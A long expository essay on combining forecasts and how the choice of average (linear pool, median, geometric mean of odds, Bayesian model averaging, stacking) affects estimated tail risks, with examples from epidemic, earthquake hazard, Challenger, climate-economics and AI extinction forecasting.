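None of these studies reran the Hub's case forecasts with a linear pool. In principle, a linear pool's 95 per cent interval can include a high case count even if only a few teams consider it plausible. With 20 teams, it is enough for one team to give an even chance of exceeding that count, because 0.5/20 is 2.5 per cent. The median ensemble's interval includes the count only if about half of the teams give at least a 2.5 per cent chance of exceeding it.

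The closest published test uses influenza. Shandross and colleagues took real forecasts of weekly hospital admissions from 42 models for the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons and combined them in different ways. The weighted interval score in the table is a proper score that penalises wide intervals and observed values that fall outside them.

| Combination | Numbers inside the 95% interval | Numbers inside the 50% interval | Weighted interval score (lower is better) |
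|---|---|---|---|
| Linear pool | 96.0% | 57.4% | 34.4 |
| Median of quantiles | 81.1% | 47.8% | 37.7 |
| Mean of quantiles | 77.9% | 46.1% | 39.5 |
| Baseline | 77.6% | 49.9% | 47.1 |

The linear pool missed 4 per cent of the numbers and the median missed 19 per cent. The pool's advantage was clearest in 2022–23, when influenza came early and peaked high. In the milder 2021–22 season, the quantile methods were more reliable, and the pool's 50 per cent intervals were too wide.

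Average coverage over two seasons can hide poor coverage in the worst weeks. *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (Mathis, Webber and colleagues, 2024) examines the CDC's own influenza ensemble, which also takes the median of the teams' quantiles. In 2022–23, its one-week-ahead 95 per cent intervals contained 86 per cent of the admission counts overall, but only 29 per cent in the worst week, in November, as admissions climbed. Four weeks ahead, coverage in the worst week was 15 per cent. Only one submitted model, labelled as human judgement, kept its coverage above 80 per cent from October to January. Shandross and colleagues report the linear pool's coverage only as an average, so it could also have been poor in the worst weeks.

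Their comparison also gives no guidance on the far tail. They built the linear pool with normal tails beyond the teams' outermost quantiles, then again with heavier lognormal tails. Both versions had the same coverage and nearly identical scores (34.393 and 34.394).

Australia used a linear pool during the pandemic. *Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* (Moss, Tobin and colleagues, 2026) evaluates about 100,000 forecasts of daily cases, up to 28 days ahead, from July 2020 to December 2022. The pool weighted two to four teams equally. Its coverage was good through the Delta wave, when case numbers in most of the country were still low, and again from April 2022.

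In the first Omicron wave, around January 2022, the pool failed much as the US Hub had. Its forecasts were overconfident, at first too low and then too high. The compartmental and similar models did not account for vaccines' reduced protection against Omicron, the changing share of infections that testing detected, or reduced contact during the school holidays. Two teams later adjusted their assumptions about testing and immunity and refitted their models, but the forecasts changed little. A linear pool would therefore probably have helped the US Hub with surges that a minority of its teams foresaw, but if the US teams made similar mistakes, it would have helped much less with Omicron.

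The Australian pool's intervals were sometimes far too wide. In the forecast for Victoria of 15 March 2022, one very uncertain model made the combined interval far wider. The consortium had judged that model consistent with the data and kept it in the pool. The forecasts tended to overshoot near the tops of waves, often predicting much larger peaks than occurred. In the autumn of 2022, the actual peaks still fell within the four-week intervals, but the forecasts were less useful as warnings.

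New evidence helped more in June 2022. Forecasts based on data up to 31 May predicted that cases would keep falling in every state and territory. On 16 June the consortium received genetic data from New South Wales, which let it estimate how much faster the BA.5 variant spread than earlier ones. The teams with transmission models included this advantage, and the next forecasts predicted increases everywhere, although reported cases were not yet rising. Cases began to climb later that month and peaked in July.

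## Earthquake hazard averaged over rival models

Seismologists may pool thousands of models, while epidemic forecasters pooled at most a few dozen. Seismologists also can't check their models within weeks, as epidemic forecasters could, because the shaking that could damage a nuclear power plant is so rare that nobody has recorded it at most sites. They usually combine the models' probabilities in a linear pool, an average with unequal weights. The result tends to be higher than most of the individual models' estimates, so averaging in this field raises the estimated tail risk, and seismologists disagree about whether it does so too much.

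### From fault to hazard curve

Probabilistic seismic hazard analysis (PSHA) estimates how often shaking at a site will exceed a given level. The analyst starts with a source model, which lists the faults and zones that could produce earthquakes, with their rates, sizes and distances from the site. A ground-motion model then turns each earthquake into a range of possible shaking at the site. A common measure is peak ground acceleration in units of g, the acceleration of gravity. For each source,

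yearly rate of shaking above a = yearly rate of earthquakes × probability that an earthquake's shaking exceeds a

The analyst adds the rates from all sources for each of many levels of a. The resulting hazard curve shows how the yearly rate falls as the shaking gets stronger.

Ground-motion models that give similar medians can give very different probabilities of extreme shaking. Suppose a fault produces one large earthquake a century, and a model gives median shaking of 0.1 g at the site, with a standard deviation of 0.6 in the natural logarithm. Shaking exceeds 0.45 g in 0.6 per cent of such earthquakes, so the yearly rate of exceeding it is 0.01 × 0.006, or 6 in 100,000. Houng, Ceferino and Abrahamson's *Fast Propagation of Epistemic Uncertainty in Seismic Hazard via Adaptive Importance Sampling* uses the same ground-motion figures to compare rival models. If one model's median is about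 a third higher and another's about a quarter lower, their probabilities of exceeding 0.246 g differ by a factor of 7, and their probabilities of exceeding 0.45 g by a factor of 17.

To include such disagreements, seismologists have used logic trees since 1984. At each uncertain step, such as the choice of ground-motion model, the tree splits into alternatives with weights that add up to 1. Each path through the tree is a complete model with its own hazard curve, and its weight is the product of the weights along the path. The mean hazard is the weighted average of the rates on all the curves. A fractile is a rate that curves with a given share of the total weight do not exceed, and the median is the 50 per cent fractile. The trees can be very large, and the one for the 2023 hazard maps of Hawaii has about 2.9 trillion end branches, according to Houng and colleagues.

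### One alarming branch

Take a tree with three branches. The first, with weight 0.6, gives a yearly rate of 1 in a million for some dangerous level of shaking. The second, with weight 0.3, gives 1 in 100,000, and the third, with weight 0.1, gives 1 in 1,000. The mean is

0.6 × 0.000001 + 0.3 × 0.00001 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.000104

or about 1 in 10,000, and the third branch supplies 97 per cent of it. The median is 1 in a million, because the first branch alone holds more than half the weight. A logarithmic pool of the three rates would give about 4 in a million.

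The mean is at least the third branch's rate times its weight, so it depends heavily on that weight. The table shows how the mean changes as the analyst moves weight from the third branch to the first.

| Weight of the third branch | Mean yearly rate | Share of the mean from the third branch | Median yearly rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 9,700 | 97% | 1 in a million |
| 0.01 | 1 in 73,000 | 73% | 1 in a million |
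| 0.001 | 1 in 210,000 | 21% | 1 in a million |
| 0 | 1 in 270,000 | 0% | 1 in a million |

Few experts could explain why a model deserves a weight of 0.01 rather than 0.1, yet that choice changes the mean more than sevenfold. The median stays the same, even if the analyst removes the model entirely.

OpenSHA's *NSHM23 Hazard Maps*, a set of maps for the 2023 US national model, come with the warning that the average "can be dominated by outlier branches". OpenSHA therefore also maps the percentile at which the mean lies and the ratio of mean to median. The maps show the acceleration that has a 2 per cent chance of being exceeded in 50 years, or is exceeded about once in 2,500 years. Five of the branches are rival models of how the crust deforms. One of them, Evans, differs from the overall mean map by 21 per cent on average, and the other four differ by 3 to 8 per cent.

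A logic tree can also make the mean too low if its outer branches are too close to the middle. Analysts often replace a continuous range of values with three branches. Houng and colleagues report that the 2023 model put the outer two branches one standard deviation from the middle, with a weight of 0.185 each, which keeps only 37 per cent of the range's variance. An older scheme with the same weights puts the outer branches 1.65 standard deviations out and keeps almost exactly the full variance. In a test with a single fault, the older scheme gave a mean rate at 0.5 g about 1.8 times that of the 2023 scheme.

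### The Livermore and EPRI studies

In the 1980s two teams estimated the earthquake hazard at nuclear power plants east of the Rocky Mountains, after the US Geological Survey had advised that a large earthquake like the one at Charleston, South Carolina, in 1886 might strike elsewhere on the eastern seaboard. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory did one study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) did the other. Both drew on the judgements of many experts. A US National Research Council panel that reviewed the studies in 1997 reported that they ranked the sites in much the same order, but that Livermore's mean hazard was consistently higher.

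The medians were much closer. In its *Guidelines for Use of Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Curves* (1992), which covered how to use the two studies at its own sites, the Department of Energy found that the medians generally differed by less than a factor of two, while the upper fractiles lay far apart. One of Livermore's ground-motion experts, known as expert 5, widened its range further. The last column of the table estimates the effect on the mean, assuming that the rates in each study follow a lognormal distribution.

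| Study | 85th percentile divided by median, at 0.2 g | Estimated mean divided by median |
|---|---|---|
| EPRI | 3.5 | 2 |
| Livermore without expert 5 | 7.2 | 6 |
| Livermore with expert 5 | 11.2 | 15 |

On these figures, expert 5 raised Livermore's mean by a factor of about 2.5. Without that expert, Livermore's mean would still have been three times EPRI's if the two medians had been equal, so one expert's model explains a large part of the gap but not all of it. Further work at Livermore traced the rest mainly to the way the team had questioned its experts. The National Research Council reports that the difference between the means shrank from orders of magnitude to small factors once the researchers took this into account.

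The dispute led the three sponsors of such work to set up the Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee. Its report, *Recommendations for Probabilistic Seismic Hazard Analysis* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1997), attributed the differences between studies more to procedure than to science. The sponsors added that rigid equal weights can let a single outlier drive the final hazard estimate.

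*Use of Technical Expert Panels* (Budnitz, Apostolakis and colleagues, 1998), a summary by the same committee, describes an expert in an earlier study who was certain that earthquakes of intensity XII, the top of the scale, would occur throughout the northeastern United States. On a panel of five, equal weighting gives this view one fifth of the total weight. The committee instead asks what share of all informed seismologists would agree. If only one in a hundred would, the view should get a weight of one in a hundred, which cuts its contribution to the mean twentyfold.

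The committee treats an expert with an alarming view as an outlier only if the expert cannot support it with data or reasoning that the other experts accept. This protects a dissenter with good evidence, but the other experts decide whether the evidence is good. The resulting mean represents what the profession believes, so it will be too low if the profession underestimates the hazard.

### Thirty site studies

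Later studies have been less extreme. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas (2026), in *Comparison of epistemic uncertainty captured in probabilistic seismic hazard assessments*, compared thirty studies of individual sites, all but one of them nuclear. For each study, they divided the shaking on the mean hazard curve by the shaking on the median curve at the same yearly rate. Most ratios lay between 1.0 and 1.5 and clustered near 1.2, but a few were two or three times higher.

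These are ratios of shaking. The ratios of rates are larger, because near a given level the rate falls roughly as a power k of the shaking, and k ranged from 1.5 to 3.5 in these studies. A shaking ratio of R therefore corresponds to a rate ratio of about R^k, so 1.2 becomes 1.3 to 1.9, and 1.5 becomes 1.8 to 4.1. The hundredfold gap in the three-branch example is possible, but the gaps in typical modern studies are far smaller.

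Aldama-Bustos and Douglas also measured the spread between the fractiles, as the standard deviation of the logarithm of the shaking. It stayed about the same, mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, for shaking expected anywhere from once in 475 years to once in 100,000 years. They had expected it to grow for rarer shaking, about which less is known. Douglas, Ulrich and colleagues (2014), in *Comparison of the Ranges of Uncertainty Captured in Different Seismic-Hazard Studies*, had already seen this at some sites. They suggested that the rarer shaking may come mainly from a well-understood fault, and the more frequent shaking from poorly understood sources.

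Even when the spread in shaking is constant, the mean rate rises further above the median rate as the shaking gets stronger, because hazard curves get steeper and the same spread in shaking produces a wider spread in rates. With a spread of 0.45 and lognormal fractiles, the mean rate is 1.3 times the median where the slope k of the hazard curve is 1.5, and 3.5 times where k is 3.5. This fits another observation in the 2026 comparison, that the mean curve often starts near the median and climbs to about the 84th percentile at long return periods.

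The finding could also mean that the trees leave out uncertainties that matter only for very rare shaking. Thirty studies that use similar methods cannot rule this out. At most sites with several studies, the later ones had a narrower spread, but at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, the proposed site for a US nuclear waste store, the spread for one type of shaking rose from about 0.2 in a preliminary study to about 0.5 in a much more thorough one. Livermore's study of the Vogtle plant in Georgia is the clearest high outlier, with about twice the average spread. Aldama-Bustos and Douglas offer their figures as a benchmark but warn analysts against anchoring on them.

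### The mean or the median

In 2005 Norman Abrahamson and Julian Bommer argued for describing hazard by its fractiles. One of their points, Douglas and colleagues report, was that the mean is highly sensitive to the most severe alternative in the tree. In the three-branch example the mean is 1 in 10,000, but nine tenths of the weight lies on rates at least ten times lower. The mean alone does not show this, while the fractiles do, with the 84th percentile at 1 in 100,000 and the 95th at 1 in 1,000. Fractiles also let a designer choose openly how cautious to be.

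McGuire, Cornell and Toro (2005), in *The Case for Using Mean Seismic Hazard*, argued that a decision that needs a single figure should always use the mean, citing the precedents of safety goals and cost-benefit analysis. In their example, the dangerous shaking would cause 10 billion dollars of damage, and the mean expected loss is about 1 million dollars a year. The median is 10,000 dollars a year, because it doesn't reflect the one-in-ten chance that the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year.

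Another argument for the mean is that it doesn't depend on where analysts draw the line between chance and ignorance. *Treatment of Uncertainty*, a chapter of the National Research Council's 1997 review, points out that analysts draw this line partly by choice, and that moving it changes every fractile but not the mean. If an analyst treated the three rates in the example as chance variation within one model, the tree would have a single branch with a rate of 1 in 10,000. The median would rise a hundredfold even though nobody had learned anything new.

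The panel made an exception for cases where new research may change the mean during a plant's lifetime. It said the design should then allow for that change, because strengthening a finished plant costs far more than a later fall in the estimate would save. In the example, research has a one in ten chance of confirming the third branch and raising the mean tenfold.

Marzocchi, Taroni and Selva, in *Accounting for Epistemic Uncertainty in PSHA*, reject the idea that the mean across models is the true hazard. They imagine two boys, one with two coins whose probabilities of heads are 0.4 and 0.3, the other with three coins whose probabilities are 0.7, 0.7 and 0.8. If someone picks a boy and then one of his coins at random before every toss, heads come up 54 per cent of the time. But a fault does not change its nature every year, so the right comparison is a single unknown coin tossed for ever.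 Its long-run frequency of heads is 0.3, 0.4, 0.7 or 0.8, none of which equals the mean of 0.54.

They prefer to treat the branches as a sample from a wider range of possible models and fit a smooth distribution to them. They calculate that with 15 branches, the true rate has about a 13 per cent chance of lying outside the range the branches cover. That figure assumes that the branches are an unbiased sample, which is doubtful when they come from experts who share the same data.

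The coin argument shows that the mean is not a prediction for one site, but it does not make the mean a bad basis for decisions. Someone who must bet once on the unknown coin should still use 0.54. A regulator with many sites is in a better position if the errors are independent, because they can then average out. The errors at the eastern US plants were not independent, because both studies applied the same ground-motion judgements across the whole region. An error in those judgements would bias the hazard estimates for every plant in the same direction.

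Experience can hardly show whether the mean or the median is closer to the true hazard. The 69 plants in the Livermore study, running for 40 years, would accumulate 2,760 site-years. If every plant had the hazard in the example, the expected number of earthquakes in that time would be 0.3 using the mean and 0.003 using the median, so a record with none would be consistent with both.

American regulators began with the median and moved to the mean. The Department of Energy took the median curves of both studies, without expert 5, because they were the most stable results, then applied a correction factor to get a "pseudo-mean". One reviewer calculated that including expert 5 would have raised the resulting peak acceleration by 25 to 40 per cent. The engineer Allin Cornell similarly proposed multiplying the median by a mean-to-median ratio from studies with better-founded uncertainty estimates.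 The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1997 guide for new plants also relied on the median hazard, on which Livermore and EPRI roughly agreed. Its 2007 guide used the mean instead, which fits the commission's existing safety targets, already stated as mean frequencies.

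## The Challenger launch and Bayesian model averaging

Earthquake analysts weight their models by judgement. Bayesian model averaging calculates the weights from data, which makes them somewhat less arbitrary. But disaster forecasts are about unusual conditions that the data usually don't cover. The last launch of the space shuttle Challenger is a standard example.

### Twenty-three earlier flights

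Challenger broke up shortly after take-off on 28 January 1986, after hot gas leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets. The boosters had six such joints, each sealed by a primary and a secondary rubber O-ring. The forecast for launch morning was 31°F, just below freezing, and no previous shuttle flight had taken off below 53°F.

The night before the launch, engineers and managers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, spent three hours discussing whether cold would harm the O-rings. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley describe the discussion in a 1989 article whose introduction Cherry reprints in *Challenger*. The participants looked at a plot of the seven earlier flights with heat damage to the O-rings. The points formed a U, with damage on both cold and warm days, and the group concluded that the record showed no effect of temperature. The plot left out the 16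 undamaged flights because the people who made it thought those flights were uninformative. Some participants wanted to wait until it was at least 53°F, but Morton Thiokol recommended launching.

Including the omitted flights shows that damage was more common at lower temperatures. In the full record, listed in Simonoff (1999), all four flights below 65°F had damage, to 5 of 24 O-rings. Only three of the 19 warmer flights did, to 4 of 114 O-rings. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley fitted a logistic regression, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of damage to temperature, using only data available before the launch. They estimated that the chance of a catastrophic joint failure was at least 13 per cent at 31°F and at least 2 per cent at 60°F.

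### Six models of the same data

This estimate extends one curve 22 degrees below the coldest flight on record. Draper (1995), in *Assessment and Propagation of Model Uncertainty*, asked how much it depends on the choice of curve. He averaged six models of one step in the calculation, the chance that the primary O-ring in a given joint erodes at 31°F. Three use temperature alone, with S-curves of slightly different shapes. The fourth uses temperature and the pressure applied in the joints' leak tests, and the fifth uses temperature and its square. The sixth ignores temperature, as did some of the people who discussed the launch.

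Bayesian model averaging is a linear pool in which each model's weight is its probability given the data. With n models, the weight of model k is

wₖ = PₖLₖ / (P₁L₁ + P₂L₂ + … + PₙLₙ)

Pₖ is the probability that the analyst gave model k before seeing the data. Lₖ, the marginal likelihood, is the probability that the model assigned to the observed data, averaged over the possible values of its parameters. If two models have equal prior probabilities and one assigned the data ten times the probability that the other did, their weights become 10/11 and 1/11. Draper gave each of the six models a prior probability of one sixth.

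| Model | Weight after the data | Mean chance of erosion at 31°F |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature, complementary log-log curve | 28.2% | 97% |
| Temperature, logistic curve | 28.6% | 90% |
| Temperature, probit curve | 30.0% | 85% |
| Temperature and test pressure | 6.4% | 88% |
| Temperature and its square | 6.3% | 54% |
| No effect of temperature | 0.5% | 5% |
| Average of all six | 100% | 88% |

The data were enough to discredit the model without a temperature effect. The three S-curves almost coincide between 53°F and 81°F, so the data could not separate them. At 31°F, however, the chance that an O-ring escapes erosion is 3 per cent under one curve and 15 per cent under another.

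Averaging did not change the mean estimate of 88 per cent from Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley's single model, but it widened the 90 per cent range from 50–100 to 33–100 per cent. Draper estimated that the average contains about as much information as one observation of a joint at 31°F, compared with about three implied by the single model. The added uncertainty did not justify launching, because nearly all of the range was still far above any acceptable risk.

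In the discussion printed with the paper, A. P. Grieve, a statistician in the drug industry, objected that not everyone would start with equal weights. By a rough calculation from the table, someone who began 90 per cent sure that temperature had no effect, and divided the rest equally among the other models, would have ended about 18 per cent sure, with a mean chance of erosion of about 73 per cent. The seven damaged flights and 16 undamaged ones were enough to outweigh a strong prior opinion. The analyst did have to give the alternatives some weight, because a model that starts with zero weight keeps it whatever the data.

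### A wider forecast that still missed

Draper's other example is a forecast of the price of oil. In 1980 the Energy Modeling Forum at Stanford University ran ten economic models under 12 scenarios for supply, demand and growth. Its report concentrated on one "reference" scenario. Under that scenario, the models' forecasts for 1986 averaged about $39 a barrel, and their spread implied a 90 per cent range of $27 to $51. The actual price was about $13. Governments and companies had by then invested an estimated $500 billion based on this and similar forecasts.

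Draper redid the forecast by averaging over all 12 scenarios and all ten models, with an allowance for each model's own error. The mean rose to $46 and the 90 per cent range widened to $20–92, which still did not include the actual price of $13. The first percentile was $14, so the averaged forecast gave a price of $13 or less a chance of slightly under 1 in 100. If the narrow forecast was a normal distribution, it gave such a price a chance of about 1 in 5,500. On that assumption, averaging raised the probability about fiftyfold but still left the outcome very unlikely.

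Most of the added width was toward high prices, away from the actual price. Two scenarios with a sudden fall in OPEC's production had mean prices of $82 and $121, while the lowest scenario mean was $29. Draper chose the scenario weights and the error allowance himself, years after the event, though he found similar results with other weights. He doubted that any list of scenarios could be complete. An analyst might reserve some probability for "other", he wrote, but nobody can say how much, or which prices it should cover.

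### Averaging over an unknown spread

Analysts can also average over the unknown parameters of a single model, which thickens the tail. Suppose an analyst has ten observations from a normal distribution, with a sample mean of 0 and a sample standard deviation of 1. The simplest forecast plugs these two numbers into the normal formula and gives an outcome above 5 a probability of about 3 in 10 million.

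But ten observations do not fix the standard deviation. Under the usual assumption that no scale is favoured in advance, there is a 1.3 per cent chance that the true value is above 2, and at 2 an outcome above 5 has a probability of 6 in 1,000. The Bayesian forecast averages over all the means and standard deviations that could have produced the sample, each weighted by its probability given the data. The result is a Student-t distribution:

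Y = m + s × √(1 + 1/n) × t

Here m and s are the sample mean and standard deviation, n is the number of observations, and t follows the standard Student-t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. Under this forecast, the probability of an outcome above 5 is about 5 in 10,000, which is about 1,800 times the plug-in probability.

| Observations | Probability above 5, plug-in normal | Probability above 5, Student-t | Ratio |
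|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 in 10 million | 5 in 10,000 | 1,800 |
| 30 | 3 in 10 million | 1.6 in 100,000 | 56 |
| 100 | 3 in 10 million | 1.4 in a million | 5 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 10 million | 3.4 in 10 million | 1.2 |

The higher figure is also right as a frequency. If many analysts each drew ten observations from some normal distribution, an eleventh observation would lie more than five sample standard deviations above the sample mean about 5 times in 10,000. The plug-in forecast understates the risk because it treats the estimated mean and standard deviation as the true values.

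More data close the gap between the Student-t and plug-in forecasts at any fixed threshold, but not in the far tail. With 100 observations, the Student-t probability of exceeding 10 is still about nine million times the plug-in probability. The Student-t tail falls as a power of the threshold, with a tail index of 1/(n − 1), while the normal tail has an index of 0. These results assume normal outcomes. If the true distribution has a heavier tail, the Student-t forecast can also be too low.

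### Weights earned on ordinary days

Averaging over rival models can have the opposite effect, because every observation changes the models' weights and few observations come from the tail. Suppose a plant has an accident on one day in 1,000. A precise model forecasts ordinary days perfectly but puts the chance of an accident at 3 in 10 million. A cautious model has the right chance of an accident, but its forecasts for ordinary days are off centre by 0.13 standard deviations, so it gives the outcome of an ordinary day about 1 per cent less probability than the precise model. The two models start with equal weights.

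| Record so far | Weight of the cautious model | Averaged chance of an accident per day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1 in 2,000 |
| 100 ordinary days | 27% | 1 in 3,700 |
| 500 ordinary days | 0.7% | 1 in 150,000 |
| 1,000 ordinary days | 0.004% | 1 in 2.9 million |
| 1,000 days with one accident | 13% | 1 in 7,900 |
| 10,000 days with ten accidents | practically 0 | 1 in 3.3 million |

A run of 1,000 days without an accident has a 37 per cent chance, so the fourth row could easily be luck. The last row is worse, because ten accidents have happened, as the cautious model implied, and the averaged chance of an accident is still 3 in 10 million. Each accident multiplies the cautious model's relative weight by about 3,300, but 1,000 ordinary days divide it by about 23,000. Brehmer and Strokorb's theorem about scoring rules describes a related difficulty, since an error in the tail can hardly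 change a score over all outcomes.

Minka (2002), in *Bayesian model averaging is not model combination*, explains why the weights behave this way. The method assumes that exactly one of the models produced all the data, and the weights express only doubt about which one, which disappears as data accumulate. If two classifiers have error rates of 20 and 19.99 per cent, he writes, the second eventually gets all the weight. In his own example, three circles overlap and a point belongs to a class if it lies inside at least two of them. An equal vote of the three circles is always right, but the Bayesian average moves its weight to one circle, so its accuracy falls as the training data grow.

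David Spiegelhalter raised the same point in the discussion of Draper's paper, calling the tendency for one model to receive all the weight "sometimes disquieting". He suggested using a few very different models for small samples and a much finer range of models for large ones.

### Stacking

Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2017), in *Using stacking to average Bayesian predictive distributions*, propose a different way to set the weights when none of the models is true. Stacking asks which mixture would have predicted the data best. It fits each model with one observation left out, records the probability density that the model gives to that observation, and repeats this for all n observations. It then chooses positive weights that add up to 1 and maximise

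(1/n) × Σᵢ log[w₁p₁(yᵢ) + w₂p₂(yᵢ) + …]

where pₖ(yᵢ) is model k's density for the left-out observation yᵢ. The score belongs to the mixture as a whole, so a model that is poor on most days can keep some weight if it covers cases that the others miss.

In one of their simulations, the data come from a normal distribution with mean 3.4 and standard deviation 1, and the eight candidate models have whole-number means from 1 to 8. As the sample grows, Bayesian model averaging settles on the model with mean 3, while stacking keeps a combination of models. The effect on the tail can be calculated from the normal formula. The true probability of an outcome above 7.4 is 3.2 in 100,000. If the sample mean is exactly 3.4, the Bayesian average gives three times that probability after ten observations, when the model with mean 4 still holds 27 per cent of the weight, and one-sixth of it after 200 observations.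 With a very large sample, stacking would put roughly 60 per cent of the weight on the model with mean 3 and 40 per cent on the model with mean 4, and would give about four times the true probability.

Stacking also works better than Bayesian model averaging when the list contains near-duplicates. When Yao and colleagues added copies of one model, Bayesian model averaging gave that model more and more weight and the averaged forecasts got worse, while the stacking results did not change. Draper's list for Challenger had three near-duplicates, the S-curves in temperature alone, which together held 87 per cent of the weight. If the list had included only the logistic curve of those three, the average chance of erosion would have been about 83 per cent instead of 88.

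Another weakness of Bayesian weights is that they depend on how vague the prior distributions for each model's parameters are. Yao and colleagues give the example of a parameter that probably lies between −1 and 1. Widening its prior from a scale of 10 to a scale of 100 barely changes the model's forecasts but divides the model's weight by about ten. A model with an extra, poorly known parameter for extreme events can lose most of its weight this way.

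In the plant example, stacking on a long record with one accident per 1,000 days would give the cautious model about a fifth of the weight and put the daily chance of an accident at about 1 in 4,800. That is about five times too low, while the Bayesian average is more than 3,000 times too low. But on a record without accidents, stacking gives the cautious model no weight, because it predicts better only on days with accidents. Yao and colleagues also warn that the weights are unstable in small samples, particularly those with fewer than about five observations per parameter.

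### Fat tails in climate economics

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, the economist Martin Weitzman (2009) used the Student-t result to argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis may fail for climate change. He started from climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. He averaged the 95th percentiles of 22 published estimates, which is quantile averaging, and got 7°C. After a rough allowance for gases that warming itself would release, he assumed a 5 per cent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance of more than 20°C, figures he described as extremely crude.

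His theoretical argument does not depend on them. Let Y be the logarithm of future consumption relative to today's. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to poorer people, and in the standard model its value is proportional to

e^(−ηY)

where η measures aversion to risk. If Y is normal with a known standard deviation, the average of this value is finite. If the analyst has to learn the standard deviation from data, Y follows a Student-t distribution. Its probabilities fall only as a power of the size of the loss, while the value of an extra unit grows exponentially, so the average is infinite however large the sample. Weitzman called a general version of this result the dismal theorem.

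Weitzman made the average finite by setting a floor under consumption, which he derived from the amount people will pay to reduce a risk of death. With η = 2 and a life worth 100 times yearly consumption, the floor is 1 per cent of today's consumption. If a life is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption, the floor is 0.1 per cent. The answer depends heavily on this floor, which nobody knows how to set, and Weitzman thought any other way of making the average finite would have the same defect.

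Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, accepted that the choice of distribution matters but found the theorem's conditions too restrictive for many uncertain situations. Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, set out the objections in more detail. The theorem needs the loss from falling consumption to grow without limit as consumption approaches zero. A society with such preferences would spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid however small the chance of impact. Fat tails alone are also not enough, because the average loss stays finite if the tail falls fast enough relative to risk aversion. Nordhaus argued that evidence from past climates puts an upper limit on climate sensitivity, though a fairly high one, and that past collapses in consumption do not show a fat enough tail. He added that the theorem contains no policies, and that an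 infinite expected loss gives no guidance if no available policy changes the worst outcomes.

*Testing the dismal theorem* measured the tail index of estimates of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide. Two of three widely used climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates, which count future losses almost as heavily as present ones, and a collection of previously published estimates gave it qualified support.

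## Forecasts of human extinction from AI

Climate economists can compare their models with past climates, but there is no record of AI causing human extinction. Estimates of that risk therefore rest on judgement, and the people who give them disagree by factors of thousands or more. The analyst's choice of average can affect whether the combined estimate looks alarming.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

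The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who have an unusually good record on questions about the next year or two, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. They first made forecasts alone, then joined online groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and typically spent dozens of hours on the task, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). Forecasts for 2100 could not be checked in time to reward their accuracy, so the organisers rewarded persuasive arguments and accurate predictions of what other participants would say.

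| Median forecast for 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* reports that few participants changed their minds, even though they could earn money by persuading others. The experts may also have been more worried than others in their professions. About 42 per cent of them had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, where concern about AI is common, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters.

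By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found superforecasters and experts about equally accurate overall. Both groups underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3 per cent chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts had given it 8.6 per cent, but it did reach that standard. A person's accuracy on the short-run questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimate of extinction risk, so it gives little help in deciding whose estimate to believe.

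### Three averages of the same forecasts

The tournament produced 163 forecasts of AI extinction by 2100. Seven were exactly zero. The table leaves those out and turns the other 156 into yearly risks with the formula

yearly risk = 1 − (1 − risk by 2100)^(1/78)

| Average of the 156 forecasts | Yearly risk | Risk by 2100 if that yearly risk lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.120% | 8.9% |
| Median | 0.0129% | 1.0% |
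| Geometric mean of odds | 0.0055% | 0.43% |

The mean forecast is about 22 times the geometric mean. The highest forecast, 3.19 per cent a year, implies a 92 per cent chance of extinction by 2100 and accounts for 17 per cent of the mean. The eight highest forecasts together account for at least 39 per cent. The geometric mean depends just as heavily on the lowest forecasts, the smallest of which, excluding zeros, was about 1 in 8 trillion a year.

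Seven participants, or 4 per cent, forecast zero. Including their forecasts lowers the mean only from 0.120 to 0.115 per cent, but it makes the geometric mean zero. If the analyst instead treats the zeros as equal to the lowest non-zero forecast, the geometric mean is 0.0023 per cent, less than half its value when they are left out. An analyst who uses the geometric mean therefore has to decide how to interpret the zeros.

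The last column of the table overstates the linear pool's risk by 2100 because it treats the pooled yearly risk as constant. Suppose one expert gives an institution a 10 per cent chance of failing each year and another gives it 0.1 per cent. The mean, 5.05 per cent, would imply an expected life of about 20 years if it stayed constant. But the experts expect the institution to last 10 years and 1,000 years respectively, a mean of 505. Each year that the institution survives is evidence for the second expert's forecast, so the pooled yearly risk should fall over time. The mean of the participants' forecasts for 2100 must therefore be below 8.9 per cent.

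Even a 22-fold gap is small compared with the effect of the answer format. In a survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages and 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds. The organisers expected their own participants to be less affected by the format, but did not test this.

### The case for averaging odds

Supporters of the geometric mean of odds first cite its accuracy. In 2014 Satopää and colleagues compared ways of pooling 1,300 forecasters' answers to 69 geopolitical questions, and the geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than the mean or median of the probabilities. It also scored best in a later comparison on 847 settled questions from the forecasting website Metaculus, with a Brier score of 0.130, compared with 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean.

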